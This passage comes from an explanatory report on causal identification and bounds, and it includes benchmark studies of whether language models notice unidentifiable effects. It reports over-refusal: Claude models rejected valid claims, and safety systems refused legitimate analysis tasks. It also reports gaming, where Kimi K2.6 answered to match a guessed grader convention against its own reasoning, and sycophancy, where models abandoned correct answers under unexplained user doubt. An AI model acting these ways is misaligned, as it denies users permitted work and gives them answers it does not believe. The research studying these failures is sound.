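A regression will usually still return a number, because it fills the empty cell by extrapolation, for example by assuming that the drug helps severe patients as much as mild ones. That assumption gives 0.2 in the hospital example, but nothing in the records supports it. Flexible machine-learning methods need such assumptions too. Zivich and colleagues used a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to estimate each person's probability of treatment. When each final group in a tree had to contain at least ten people, the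 estimates were close to those of a simple regression. With a minimum of five, the forest could estimate a zero probability of going untreated for the problem group, and calculating the effect then required dividing by zero.

Another response is to drop the severe patients and report the effect for mild ones. This is valid, but *Synthesis estimators for positivity violations with a continuous covariate* (2023) notes that it answers a different question. Applying the result to all patients again assumes that the effect is the same in both groups.

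Knowledge of the mechanism can sometimes make up for missing overlap. *Addressing an extreme positivity violation* (2025), which tries to separate the effects of surgery from those of anaesthesia, describes assumptions that allow this. Suppose everyone over 80 gets a drug, and age affects the outcome only through blood pressure, which the drug does not change. The analyst can then compare the over-80s with younger, untreated people who have the same blood pressure.

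The proofs behind algorithms that identify effects from a graph also assume positivity. *On Identifiability of Conditional Causal Effects* (2023) points out that an effect that is identifiable under positivity can be unidentifiable without it. Derivations cancel the same probability from both sides of an equation, which is invalid if that probability is zero. A program that labels synthetic problems with the ID algorithm therefore has to check the treatment probabilities as well as the graph, or it will mark some unanswerable questions as answerable.

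Researchers often skip this check, although positivity is the one standard assumption they can compare directly with the data. *Causal inference using observational intensive care unit data* reviewed 79 studies and found no mention of positivity in 54.

### When the graph is unknown

So far we have assumed that the analyst knows the graph. Without it, even the direction of an effect may be unknown. If $X$ and $Y$ are associated and there are no hidden variables, then $X$ may cause $Y$ or $Y$ may cause $X$. If $Y$ causes $X$, changing $X$ has no effect on $Y$.

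A third variable does not necessarily help. Suppose that exercise, sleep and mood are all associated, but that exercise and mood are unrelated among people who sleep equally well. Three graphs imply this pattern:

- exercise → sleep → mood
- exercise ← sleep → mood
- exercise ← sleep ← mood

Ni (2026), in *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence*, works through the linear case with normally distributed noise. In the first graph, if a one-unit increase in the first variable raises the second by $b$, and a one-unit increase in the second raises the third by $c$, the first variable's effect on the third is $bc$. That effect is zero in the other two graphs, yet all three can generate the same distribution.

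Graphs that imply the same independences form a Markov equivalence class. Two graphs without hidden variables belong to the same class if they connect the same pairs of variables and have the same unshielded colliders, which are colliders whose two causes have no arrow between them. The graph exercise → sleep ← mood is therefore in a different class. It implies that exercise and mood are unrelated overall but allows them to be related among people who sleep equally well, as with the coins. Methods that search for the class from data usually also assume faithfulness, meaning that no independence arises because two effects happen to cancel.

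A partly directed graph can represent a whole class of graphs, with an arrow where all the members agree on the direction and a plain line where they do not. *Identifying causal effects in maximally oriented partially directed acyclic graphs* (Perković, 2019) shows that, when there are no hidden variables, the effect of a single treatment is unidentifiable from such a graph exactly when some possibly causal path from treatment to outcome starts with a plain line. For example, the effect of exercise on mood is unidentifiable from the graph exercise — sleep — mood.

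Background knowledge can turn lines into arrows. If the analyst knows that exercise affects sleep and not the reverse, the first line becomes an arrow into sleep. This also settles the rest of the graph, because the second line must then point away from sleep, or sleep would be a collider.

Without such knowledge, the analyst can calculate the effect in each graph and report all the answers, as *Estimating high-dimensional intervention effects from observational data* (2008) does. The answers can differ a lot. In an example from *Minimal enumeration of all possible total effects in a Markov equivalence class* (2020), the effect of one variable on another could be 3, 2, 1.8 or 0.

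Hidden variables make the classes larger, because any association may then come from an unmeasured common cause. Jaber, Zhang and Bareinboim (2018), in *Causal Identification under Markov Equivalence*, use partial ancestral graphs, which put a small circle at each end of an edge where the members of the class disagree. Their algorithm looks for a formula that is correct for every member. Chen and Mooij (2026), in *Complete Causal Identification from Ancestral Graphs under Selection Bias*, extend this approach to selected data and prove their algorithm complete. The algorithm reports failure if the effect is unidentifiable in even one of the graphs. When it succeeds, the formula gives the effect in the selected population, which may differ from the effect in the whole population.

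The right label for a question can therefore depend on whether the question supplies the graph. The effect of exercise on mood can be identified under each of the three graphs for exercise, sleep and mood, but not by someone who has only the data and does not know which graph is right.

Assumptions about the noise can also reveal the direction. In a linear model, regressing an effect on its cause leaves a remainder that is independent of the cause. In the reverse regression, the remainder is uncorrelated with the predictor but still depends on it, unless the noise is normal. Ni shows that if none of the noise in the three-variable example is normal, this asymmetry identifies the direction of both arrows.

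A method can also infer the graph when the noise variances are equal, even if the noise is normal. If each noise term has variance 1 and $b = c = 1$, the variables in the first graph have variances 1, 2 and 3, and the smallest belongs to the first cause. But comparing variances depends on the units. Recording a length in centimetres instead of metres multiplies its variance by 10,000, which could change which variables the method identifies as causes.

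### The causal hierarchy theorem

These examples illustrate a general problem. The causal hierarchy theorem of Bareinboim and colleagues concerns three levels of question: association, intervention and counterfactual. A level collapses to the one below if every model that agrees with the true model at the lower level also agrees with it at the higher level.

Associations alone never determine the effects of all interventions. If the measured variables are associated in the true model, another model can reproduce every association with a single hidden variable that determines all of them, while none of them affects any other. If the measured variables are unrelated, another model can contain effects that do not show up in the associations.

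Experimental results determine every counterfactual only in exceptional models, such as one in which the outcome always copies the treatment. In a typical model, one can swap some responses between two hidden types of people who respond differently, which changes some counterfactual but leaves the results of every experiment the same. A model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over models has zero probability of being an exception. Ibeling and Icard (2021) similarly conclude in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* that substantive causal inference without assumptions is possible only in a "meager" set of models, meaning a set that is negligible in a topological sense rather than a probabilistic one.

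### Questions that a perfect experiment leaves open

In a large randomised trial, 50% of patients recover with the drug and 50% without it, so the average treatment effect (ATE) is zero. This would happen if the drug affected nobody and half the patients would recover either way. It would also happen if the drug helped half the patients, who recover only with it, and harmed the other half, who recover only without it.

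Who is to blame for a patient's death could depend on whether the patient would have recovered without the drug. For a patient who took the drug and did not recover, the probability of recovery without it is 0 if the drug affects nobody, and 1 if it helps half of patients and harms the other half.

In general, let $h$ be the share of people whom a treatment helps and $k$ the share whom it harms. Some people recover either way, and they count equally in both arms, so

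$$P(Y=1 \mid do(X=1)) - P(Y=1 \mid do(X=0)) = h - k.$$

A perfect experiment determines $h - k$ but not $h$ or $k$ separately. If the analyst can assume that the drug harms nobody, then $k = 0$, and equal recovery rates mean that the drug helps nobody either.

Not every counterfactual quantity is out of reach. The effect on the treated, $E[Y(1) - Y(0) \mid X=1]$, is counterfactual because it involves what would have happened to people who took the treatment if they had not. For a treatment with only two values, an experiment and ordinary observation together determine it. In Bareinboim and colleagues' prescribing example, 29% of patients take the drug. Survival is 74% among them, 32% among the rest and, as an experiment would show, 40% if nobody takes it. Let $q$ be the share of the drug's usual takers who would survive without it. Then

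$$0.71 \times 0.32 + 0.29 \times q = 0.40,$$

so $q$ is about 0.60, and the effect on the treated is about 0.74 − 0.60 = 0.14, which matches the value from the full model.

Questions about how a treatment works are harder. Suppose a treatment $X$ affects an outcome $Y$ partly by changing a third variable $M$, called a mediator. Let $M(0)$ be the value the mediator would take without the treatment, and $Y(1, M(0))$ the outcome with the treatment but with the mediator held at that value. The natural direct effect is the average of $Y(1, M(0)) - Y(0, M(0))$, which excludes the treatment's effect through the mediator. The natural indirect effect is the average of $Y(1, M(1)) - Y(1, M(0))$. The two effects add up to the ATE.

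Suppose a company offers people a job that requires them to move to the city. Without the job, half of them would live in the city and half in the country, and none would be happy. With the job, half would be happy only in the city and the other half only in the country. The direct effect of the job is the effect it would have if everyone still lived where they would have lived without it. That effect is 1 if the people who would have chosen the city are the ones who would be happy there with the job, because then everyone would be happy, and 0 if they are the ones who would be happy only in the country, because then no one would be.

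No experiment that assigns jobs and homes at random and records only the results can tell these cases apart. In both cases, half the people given the job are happy, whether they are assigned to the city or the country. The ATE is 0.5 in both, so the indirect effect is −0.5 in the first and +0.5 in the second.

To identify natural effects, analysts usually assume that where people would live without the job is independent of where they would be happy with the job. Nobody can observe both situations for the same person. Some causal models include such assumptions and others don't. Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen's *Causal inference with a graphical hierarchy* separates the questions that analysts can answer with the epidemiologist James Robins's weaker model from those that need Pearl's model, in which the hidden influences on different variables are independent.

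| Obstacle | Smallest example | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Unmeasured confounding | A hidden variable affects both treatment and outcome | Random assignment, or measured variables that satisfy the back-door or front-door conditions |
| Selection | The outcome affects who enters the data | Data on the people left out, or population data on variables that separate selection from the outcome |
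| No overlap | One kind of person always gets the treatment | Untreated people of that kind, or a justified assumption about how they would fare |
| Unknown graph | Two associated variables, either of which may cause the other | Knowledge of the direction, an experiment, or assumptions about the noise |
| Question about who is helped or harmed | 50% recover in both arms of a trial | An assumption about individual responses, such as that the treatment harms nobody |
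| Natural direct or indirect effect | A job that also decides where people live | An assumption linking what people would do untreated to how they would fare treated |

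## Do current models notice when an effect is not identified?

Most current models often fail to notice when an effect is not identified. In a test of twelve models, one abstained on nearly every unidentifiable effect, while most of the others gave answers for about half of them.

A model can err by answering a question whose estimand is unidentifiable (a missed abstention) or by refusing to answer one whose estimand is identifiable (a false abstention). A test has to measure both, because a model that refused every question would never miss an abstention but would be useless.

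### The CausalDS exams

Leban and colleagues built CausalDS by generating structural causal models (SCMs) and hiding them from the models under test. For each SCM, a language model wrote a story describing the causal graph in ordinary prose, and an automatic audit compared the story with the graph. The SCM also generated a table of data. An agent (a language model that can run commands on a computer) reads the story, analyses the table with code and writes its answer to a file. Because the researchers know the SCM, every question has an exact answer and, where it matters, an oracle label.

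In one story, whether a farmer irrigates depends on a subsidy and on how permeable the soil is. Irrigation increases soil erosion, and permeable soil erodes less. The story states that nobody observes permeability, so irrigation and erosion share an unmeasured cause, and the subsidy is an instrument. The question asks which variables an analyst must not adjust for when estimating the average treatment effect (ATE) of irrigation on erosion. A model can list variables, reply that adjustment is impossible but the ATE is identifiable in some other way, or reply that the ATE is not identifiable. The third reply is correct, but most models chose the second.

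The story in this example mentions the hidden cause, and the question offers abstention as an option. Someone who uploads a spreadsheet and asks whether irrigation causes erosion may do neither, so real use could well be harder.

The "realistic" exam has 100 tasks, in proportions that partly follow published studies and earlier benchmarks. The researchers chose the share of unidentifiable questions themselves, because 99.6% of the problems in their sources had identifiable effects. The "hard" exam has 200 tasks. It concentrates on identification and effect estimation, and it often replaces important variables with several noisy measurements. The noise makes effects harder to estimate but never changes whether they are identifiable. Twelve agents took each exam three times.

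The agents could work out from the story which variables affected which, but they often drew the wrong conclusion about what the data could show. On the realistic exam, they reconstructed the graph perfectly in 606 of 612 attempts across the 17 tasks that required it. Three of the six failures were refusals on safety grounds.

### How often the models abstained

The table gives averages over three runs. For each exam, the three percentages together account for all the unidentifiable tasks plus any identifiable tasks that the model refused.

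| Model | Realistic: correct | Realistic: missed | Realistic: false | Hard: correct | Hard: missed | Hard: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 95.8% | 4.2% | 0.0% | 99.4% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.5% | 21.8% | 5.7% | 72.7% | 10.5% | 16.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 60.4% | 39.6% | 0.0% | 56.8% | 30.8% | 12.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.2% | 38.8% | 2.0% | 48.3% | 48.3% | 3.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 54.6% | 41.7% | 3.7% | 74.2% | 18.1% | 7.7% |
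| Claude Fable 5.1 | 52.1% | 47.9% | 0.0% | 84.1% | 14.7% | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 48.0% | 48.0% | 3.9% | 83.0% | 8.8% | 8.2% |
| K2-MoVA 36B-A4B | 47.9% | 41.1% | 10.9% | 63.4% | 19.8% | 16.8% |
| GLM 5.3 | 45.8% | 54.2% | 0.0% | 67.2% | 21.7% | 11.1% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 41.2% | 52.9% | 5.9% | 46.9% | 34.3% | 18.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 34.4% | 63.6% | 2.0% | 48.6% | 47.5% | 4.0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 29.1% | 65.2% | 5.7% | 35.2% | 44.6% | 20.2% |

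Most models did well on questions that had an answer. On the realistic exam, eight of the twelve correctly answered at least 96% of the identifiable right-or-wrong questions. Claude Opus 4.8 answered all of them correctly but abstained on only 60% of the unidentifiable questions.

The realistic exam has 16 unidentifiable questions, so each is worth about 6 percentage points. Over three runs, GPT-6 Astra abstained correctly 46 times out of 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 did so 25 times. The choice of questions is unlikely to explain a gap that large, but the ranking of models that scored between 40% and 60% means very little.

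Some of Fable's missed abstentions may not be causal errors, because Anthropic's safety system refused some of the realistic tasks and the exam counts a missing answer to a right-or-wrong question as a failure. Before sampling the hard exam, Leban and colleagues removed 67 of 686 candidate scenes because they had triggered such refusals, and Fable abstained correctly 84% of the time on that exam. But the refusals may not explain much of this improvement. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash improved just as much, from 48% to 83%, without any reported safety refusals, and the two exams contain different mixes of graphs and questions.

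The false-abstention column does not give the share of identifiable tasks that a model refused. GPT-5.5's figure on the hard exam is 16.8%, but it refused about 11 of the 144 identifiable tasks per run.

Some models changed their verdicts between attempts at the same question. GPT-5.5 passed 91% of the hard exam's right-or-wrong tasks, including abstentions, in at least one of three runs, but only 64% in all three. GPT-6 Astra passed 95% in at least one run and 87% in all three. Working longer did not lead to better judgment. Astra used about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per realistic task, fewer than any other model, while K2-MoVA used about 456,000 and abstained correctly less than half the time.

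Models that were good at abstaining were not always good at estimating. Astra came first overall on the realistic exam but fourth on the hard one, largely because its confidence intervals were poor when the measurements were noisy.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and Google's Gemini 4 have since replaced several of the models in the table.

### Instruments and front doors

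Across both exams and all runs, the twelve models claimed 796 times that an unidentifiable effect was identifiable. Of these claims, 502 concerned graphs built around an instrument. Another 243 concerned larger graphs that included a variable resembling an instrument.

Most of the models abstained reliably when the graph had no instrument. Besides the instrument graph, the benchmark has one other basic type of graph whose ATE is always unidentifiable, and on the hard exam ten of the twelve models abstained correctly on more than 92% of those tasks. On the instrument tasks, pass rates ranged from 30% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 100% for GPT-6 Astra.

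Leban and colleagues also examined 1,971 transcripts from eight leading models, most of them from failed tasks, to find where the reasoning went wrong. In 61% of wrong answers to right-or-wrong questions, the error was already in the model's first causal plan. Typically, the model planned to use an instrument to estimate an ATE that the instrument could not identify. In the irrigation task, most models reasoned that because no adjustment set existed, the subsidy must identify the ATE. Kimi K2.6 worked out that the subsidy identifies only the effect on compliers, the farmers whose decision depends on it, but answered as if the ATE were identifiable because it guessed that the grader followed that convention.

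False abstentions clustered on front-door graphs. In the vaccine example earlier, nobody measured caution, but the data on antibodies still identified the vaccine's effect. On such a graph, a model would notice the unmeasured common cause, declare the effect unidentifiable and never try the front-door formula. The average pass rate on the hard exam's 30 front-door tasks was 41%. GPT-6 Astra passed 87% and Claude Fable 5.1 passed 83%, while Gemma 4 26B passed 4%. These rates somewhat overstate the problem, because they count a numerical task only if the model refuses it.

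Making a model more cautious would therefore not fix its judgment. It might stop the model from concluding too readily that an effect is identified because there is an instrument, but it would probably also make the model wrongly abstain on more front-door questions. False abstentions already make up 41% of GPT-5.5's reasoning errors, compared with 19% for the twelve models combined. To get both kinds of problem right, a model has to work out what the whole graph implies, because relying only on the presence of an instrument or a hidden confounder gives the wrong answer in some cases.

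### Is it wrong to answer from an instrument?

An economist might object that the exam's treatment of instruments penalises ordinary professional practice. If an effect is linear and the same for everyone, the usual instrument estimate equals the ATE, as in the training-course example. Analysts sometimes assume such an effect, as Claude Opus 4.8 did in the irrigation task.

Leban and colleagues call this move a "linearity rescue" and count it as an error. They ask whether the graph in the story and the distribution of the observed variables determine the ATE, and the irrigation story does not say that the effect is linear or the same for every farm. The assumption would also usually be false in their simulated worlds, where only about 15% of scenes have purely linear equations for their continuous variables.

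This is a good reply when a model presents the number as *the* average effect. It is less convincing when the model's answer is "If the effect is linear and the same on every farm, the ATE is this number." That answer would be correct and useful, but an exam that accepts only a number or an abstention doesn't allow it.

### Accepting good claims and rejecting bad ones

*CausalT5k* (Geng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tested a less formal skill, judging whether a short story justifies a causal claim. Students and language models wrote the benchmark's 5,147 cases, which cover ten fields, from medicine to sport. Some stories describe a sound design, such as a randomised trial. Others contain a trap, such as confounding, selection bias or reverse causation. The stories come with no dataset to analyse.

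*Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (Chang, 2026) used a 454-case subset called CausalT3. The two papers report the same figures for the tests in the table below. The first two columns come from 100 cases, half valid and half invalid. The last two come from 304 cases in which the user challenged the model's first answer.

| Model | Valid claims accepted | Invalid claims rejected | Correct before challenge | Correct after challenge |
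|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100% | 100% | 98.0% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 90% | 100% | 87.8% | 84.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 90% | 100% | 61.8% | 87.2% |
| Claude Sonnet | 60% | 100% | 96.7% | 27.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 40% | 96% | 81.6% | 20.7% |

Nearly every model rejected nearly every invalid claim, but the two Claude models also rejected many valid ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku denied that striking a match had caused it to light, because oxygen, the make-up of the match head and the absence of wind were also necessary. It accepted 40% of the 50 valid claims (95% confidence interval 26% to 55%), while GPT-4 Turbo accepted all of them.

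The user offered no new information, writing only "I suspect your answer may not be accurate" and asking the model to think again. Claude Sonnet then abandoned three quarters of its correct answers. GPT-3.5 improved, because it changed all its wrong answers and only about a fifth of its right ones. In Chang's tests, most models kept their answers when the user merely said that the flawed reasoning seemed sound. Expressing doubt about the model's own answer was much more likely to make it change that answer.

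All these models are now old, and it is unclear which Claude Sonnet the table describes. Geng and colleagues attribute the figures to Claude Sonnet 4.5, while Chang attributes them to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The results show that a model can fail in these ways, but they are weak evidence of how often current models do.

CausalT5k and CausalDS also treat instruments differently, but their answers are compatible because their questions differ. CausalT5k lists an instrument among the sound designs, where a model should accept the causal claim, whereas CausalDS requires abstention for most questions about an instrument and the ATE. In the training-course lottery, the difference in earnings between winners and losers proves that the course affects somebody, but it does not give the ATE. A model trained to react to the word "instrument" without checking the estimand would get one of these questions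 wrong.

### When the labels are a matter of judgment

The labels in CausalT5k rely more on human judgment than the oracle labels in CausalDS do, although solvers checked the harder cases. Agreement on the recorded answers had reached 94% by the end of the review, so a difference of a few points between two models' scores on CausalT5k may come from the labels rather than the models.

Some labels are open to dispute. One story attributes Germany's hyperinflation in the early 1920s to the government printing money to cover its deficits. The official answer is that this claim is invalid, because the story doesn't compare what happened with what would have happened under another policy. All six models that Geng and colleagues tested on this case accepted the claim. Their answers relied on a well-documented mechanism that a historian would also use. The case tests whether a model will set aside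 background knowledge and judge only the story. Of the 42 cases that at least four of the six models got wrong, 33 were about history.

Outside knowledge can also mislead models. *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduced another benchmark, CausalPitfalls, and includes an example in which renaming a drink changed a model's verdict on the same data. Leban and colleagues changed the stories and variable names in CausalDS while keeping the underlying problems the same, and found that results stayed stable. The effect of a name may therefore depend on how strongly it suggests an answer.

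The labels for counterfactual questions are harder still to interpret. A claim can be valid, invalid or "conditional", meaning that the answer depends on a fact missing from the story. Two of Chang's examples have different labels, although neither story explains how the button works. In the first, Alice presses a button and a light turns on. The question is whether the light would have stayed off if she had not pressed it, and the official answer is "conditional", since something else might have turned it on. In the second, Bob presses a button and a machine beeps. The official answer is that the machine would not have beeped otherwise, and GPT-5.2's answer of "conditional" counts as excessive hedging.

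GPT-5.2's overall results on these questions look contradictory too. Both papers report that it answered 59.5% correctly and hedged too much on 15%. But Chang also reports that it answered "conditional" 92% of the time and rejected only 20% of invalid claims, compared with 75% for the older GPT-4 Turbo. These figures cannot all describe the same set of answers, because Chang's breakdown of errors lists 10% of GPT-5.2's answers as too categorical, so at most 90% could have been "conditional".

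Neither paper explains the discrepancy, but the figures may be based on different numbers of answers. The 92% figure comes from 100 cases, while 59.5% is impossible with 100 cases but is exactly 119 out of 200. Chang lists two sets of instructions for these questions, only one of which allowed "conditional" as an answer, so the milder figures may combine both. They may instead come from a larger set of questions, since Geng and colleagues mention 200 counterfactual cases. Until someone settles this, the evidence that GPT-5.2 was much worse than its predecessor at counterfactuals is weak.

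### Naming a flaw without acting on it

A model may describe a problem correctly and still reach a conclusion that does not fit it. Geng and colleagues gave five models 1,000 stories with labelled traps and compared each model's explanation with its conclusion. The models named the trap in 77% to 91% of cases, but in 48% to 55% of all cases they named it and still did not reject the claim. Only 26% to 42% of responses both identified the trap and reached a conclusion that fitted it.

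In one story, countries that eat more chocolate win more Nobel prizes. GPT-4o wrote that national wealth affects both chocolate consumption and research funding, but its conclusion was still that the evidence "weakly supports a positive relationship".

The figure of about half does not hold generally. On a different set of 1,360 stories in the same benchmark, Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted an unsupported causal claim only 1.5% of the time, whereas it named a flaw without acting on it 55% of the time. The paper does not reconcile the two results. The stories may differ in difficulty, or the scoring may penalize a hedged conclusion like GPT-4o's more than a plain yes or no.

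CausalDS offers some independent evidence of the same gap. On the hard exam, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 79% of the abstention tasks about identification, but only 36% of those about estimating the ATE. A model may therefore say correctly that an effect is not identifiable when asked directly, yet still give a number when asked for an estimate. The comparison is imperfect because the two kinds of task used different stories. Not every model showed the gap. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did slightly better when asked for an estimate, and GPT-6 Astra passed every task of both kinds.

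People usually ask what an effect is without first asking whether it is identifiable, so a test with only identification questions would overstate how reliably a model like Gemini avoids giving users unsupported numbers.

Chang tried to close the gap while the model was answering. A judge that does not know the correct answer checks whether the model's verdict follows from its own reasoning. If it doesn't, the model has to try again and is told to be more sceptical. If it keeps failing, it is also told to set out its reasoning in more detail. On 500 mathematics problems with misleading hints, GPT-5.1 adopted the wrong hint 11.4% of the time when told to reason step by step and never with the judge. The judge also made it reject 12% of correct hints. On the causal questions, Chang reports that GPT-5.2 answered "conditional" less often. The method cannot correct a mistaken belief. If a model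 consistently reasons that an instrument identifies the ATE, the judge will pass its answer because it follows from that reasoning.

### Separating "cannot know" from "does not use"

Any method that has only the table must give the same answer for worlds A and B. Giving the same answer is a mistake only if the method also has information that distinguishes them. Bai (2026), in *Forecasting Associations, Not Interventions*, built a test around this distinction. It covers time-series forecasting models rather than language models, but both face the same problem. A company can give a forecasting model a planned series of prices and ask what sales would follow. The model learned from records in which factors such as demand may have influenced both prices and sales.

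Bai simulated histories in which a third variable drives both the control (the price, say) and the outcome, and histories in which the control varies at random. The true effect of the control is 1 in both. The confounding gap is the difference between the effects that a model reports from the two kinds of history:

$$\text{gap} = \text{mean estimate from confounded histories} - \text{mean estimate from randomised histories}.$$

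With the confounder hidden, the forecasting model Chronos-2 had a gap of 0.77. The effect was unidentifiable from the confounded histories, so this gap alone does not prove that the model failed to use information. Bai then supplied the confounder's past and future values. With these values, ordinary least-squares regression can adjust for the confounder and has a gap of zero. Chronos-2 still had a gap of 0.40, and the gap for another model, TiRex-2, rose from 0.62 to 0.77.

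A model can have a small gap without having found the effect. A version of a third model, TimesFM-2.5, had a gap of zero because it ignored the control, much as a language model could avoid missed abstentions by refusing to answer anything.

Bai therefore also used matched pairs of simulated systems that, like worlds A and B, have different effects but produce the same observational distribution. Once the effect became identifiable, a model's answers for the two systems should have differed by as much as the true effects did. Least squares recovered 100% of that difference, Chronos-2 75% and TiRex-2 34%.

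Bai trained linear classifiers on the internal activity of the forecasting models Chronos-2 and TiRex-2, and the classifiers distinguished confounded histories from randomised ones 94% to 96% of the time. The models' internal activity therefore contained information about confounding, but their forecasts made little use of it. The models had been trained to predict ordinary observational records accurately, and an association helps with that task whether or not it is causal.

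## What can bounds say when no single number is justified?

Data that cannot determine an effect can still rule out some values. The two-worlds table fits an average treatment effect (ATE) of 0 and an ATE of 0.4, but no world that produces the table has an ATE of 0.8. The identified set contains every effect compatible with the distribution of the data and the assumptions. It is usually an interval, and its two ends are the bounds on the effect.

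### Bounds without assumptions

James Robins in 1989 and the economist Charles Manski in 1990 derived bounds on the average treatment effect that hold whatever people's reasons for taking the treatment. Swanson, Hernán and colleagues (2018) explain in *Partial Identification of the Average Treatment Effect Using Instrumental Variables* that the analyst computes these bounds by filling in each person's unobserved potential outcome with its most extreme possible values.

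In the table, 80% of the treated half recovered, compared with 40% of the untreated half. Let $a$ be the recovery rate that the untreated people would have had with the treatment, and $b$ the rate that the treated people would have had without it. If everyone took the treatment, 0.4 + 0.5$a$ of the population would recover. If no one did, 0.2 + 0.5$b$ would. Subtracting gives

$$\text{ATE} = 0.2 + 0.5\,(a - b).$$

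In world A, $a$ is 0.8 and $b$ is 0.4, while in world B, $a$ is 0.4 and $b$ is 0.8. The table does not limit either rate, so the ATE can range from −0.3 (at $a = 0$ and $b = 1$) to 0.7 (at $a = 1$ and $b = 0$).

*Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* derives Manski's bounds for any yes-or-no treatment and outcome in the same way (2025):

$$-P(X{=}1,Y{=}0) - P(X{=}0,Y{=}1) \;\le\; \text{ATE} \;\le\; P(X{=}1,Y{=}1) + P(X{=}0,Y{=}0).$$

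The upper bound minus the lower bound is the sum of all four cells of the table, so the width is always 1. Without data, the ATE could lie anywhere from −1 to 1, so the data halve the range.

The range also always includes zero, because everyone in the data might have had the same outcome with or without the treatment. Someone who recovered with it, for example, might have recovered anyway. A table of treatment and outcome alone therefore cannot show that the average effect is positive or negative, however strong the association.

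For outcomes on a numerical scale, the worst-case bounds are as far apart as the lowest and highest possible outcomes. An outcome with no upper or lower limit, such as a company's profit, therefore gives no finite bounds. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) remarks that worst-case bounds are often uninteresting in practice because they include zero.

### Adding assumptions one at a time

An assumption can narrow the range by excluding some values of $a$ and $b$. Suppose the treatment never harms anyone, which economists call monotone treatment response. Then everyone who recovered without the treatment would also have recovered with it, so $a$ is at least 0.4. Everyone who stayed ill with the treatment would also have stayed ill without it, so $b$ is at most 0.8. The range becomes 0 to 0.7. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) notes that the lower bound under this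 assumption is always zero.

We could instead assume that the people who took the treatment were healthier to begin with and would have done at least as well as the others under either option. *Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects* (2015) calls this monotone treatment selection. Then $a$ is at most 0.8 and $b$ is at least 0.4, which lowers the upper bound to 0.4 and leaves the lower bound at −0.3.

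If both assumptions hold, the range is 0 to 0.4, with world A at the top and world B at the bottom. The course notes *Manski Bounds* trace this combination to a 2000 paper by Manski and John Pepper on how schooling affects wages. Its assumptions are that more schooling never lowers anyone's wage, and that people who choose more schooling would on average earn at least as much as people who choose less, if both had the same amount.

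Another possible assumption is that people choose whichever option gives them the better outcome, and may choose either when the outcomes are equal. The treatment then cannot have harmed anyone who took it and could not have helped anyone who declined it. The effect is at most 0.4, if none of the treated people who recovered would have done so without treatment, and at least −0.2, if none of the untreated people who recovered would have done so with it.

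| Assumption | Range for the ATE |
|---|---|
| None | −0.3 to 0.7 |
| The treatment harms no one | 0 to 0.7 |
| Those who took it would have done at least as well as the others under either option | −0.3 to 0.4 |
| Both of these | 0 to 0.4 |
| People choose the option that is better for them | −0.2 to 0.4 |
| A lottery decided who took it | 0.4 |

Manski's advice, as *Bounds Estimation* summarises it, is to prefer a range based on credible assumptions to a precise number that is not. But a range can still mislead if its assumptions are false. In the earlier hospital example, doctors gave a drug mostly to severely ill patients, and 58% of treated patients recovered compared with 62% of the others. An analyst who assumed that the treated patients were the healthier ones would conclude that the ATE is at most −0.04. The true effect was +0.20, which lies within the much wider bounds obtained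 without assumptions, −0.52 to 0.48.

It also matters which assumption produced which bound. If an analyst assumes that a treatment harms no one and then reports that its effect is at least zero, the lower bound restates the assumption, so a reader who doubts the assumption learns nothing from that bound.

In *Bounding Average Treatment Effects using Linear Programming*, Lafférs (2015) studied how parents' schooling affects their children's schooling and found that even a mild departure from the usual assumptions may widen the bounds substantially.

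### Sharp bounds and linear programming

Bounds can be correct but wider than necessary. In the two-worlds example, the ATE does lie between −1 and 1, but the data narrow the range to −0.3 to 0.7. Yasenov calls bounds sharp if every value between them is possible in some model that fits the data and the assumptions. The narrower bounds are sharp because $a$ and $b$ can take any values from 0 to 1 independently of each other.

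Sharp bounds are harder to find when the unknown quantities constrain one another. Balke and Pearl developed a general approach in *Counterfactual Probabilities* (2013, originally 1994). They replace all the hidden influences on a variable with a short list of response types, then search over the possible shares of each type.

One of their examples is about a party. Bob attends 90% of the parties that Ann attends and 10% of those she misses. Both missed the last one. Would Bob have come if Ann had? On any occasion Bob is in one of four states: he stays away regardless, comes only if Ann comes, comes only if she doesn't, or comes regardless. Write $q_0$, $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$ for the probabilities of these states, and suppose that they don't depend on whether Ann attends. The data require

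$$q_1 + q_3 = 0.9, \qquad q_2 + q_3 = 0.1, \qquad q_0 + q_1 + q_2 + q_3 = 1.$$

Since Bob was absent when Ann was, he was in one of the first two states, and the probability that he would have come is $q_1/(q_0+q_1)$. The equations fix the denominator at 0.9 but allow $q_1$ to be anything from 0.8 to 0.9, so the probability is between 89% and 100%. If we also know that Bob never stays away to spite Ann, then $q_2 = 0$, and the probability is exactly 8/9. It is then identifiable, meaning that its upper and lower bounds coincide.

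This is a linear program, a problem of finding the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum whose unknowns must satisfy linear equations and inequalities. Standard software solves such problems exactly.

Balke and Pearl used the method to bound treatment effects in trials where some people don't follow their assigned treatment. Assignment is the instrument, and a person can respond to it in four ways (as a complier, defier, always-taker or never-taker). The outcome can also respond to the treatment in four ways, so there are 16 types of people. Each proportion in the data is the sum of some of these types' shares of the population. For example, the proportion of people assigned to the drug who took it and improved is the total share of compliers and always-takers who would improve with it. The ATE is the share of people the drug helps minus the share it harms. The program finds the highest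 and lowest ATE that the 16 shares can produce while still matching the data.

Their 1997 paper applied this to a trial of cholestyramine, a drug that lowers cholesterol. They counted patients as improved if their cholesterol fell by at least 28 points:

| Assigned to | Took it, improved | Took it, not improved | Did not take it, improved | Did not take it, not improved |
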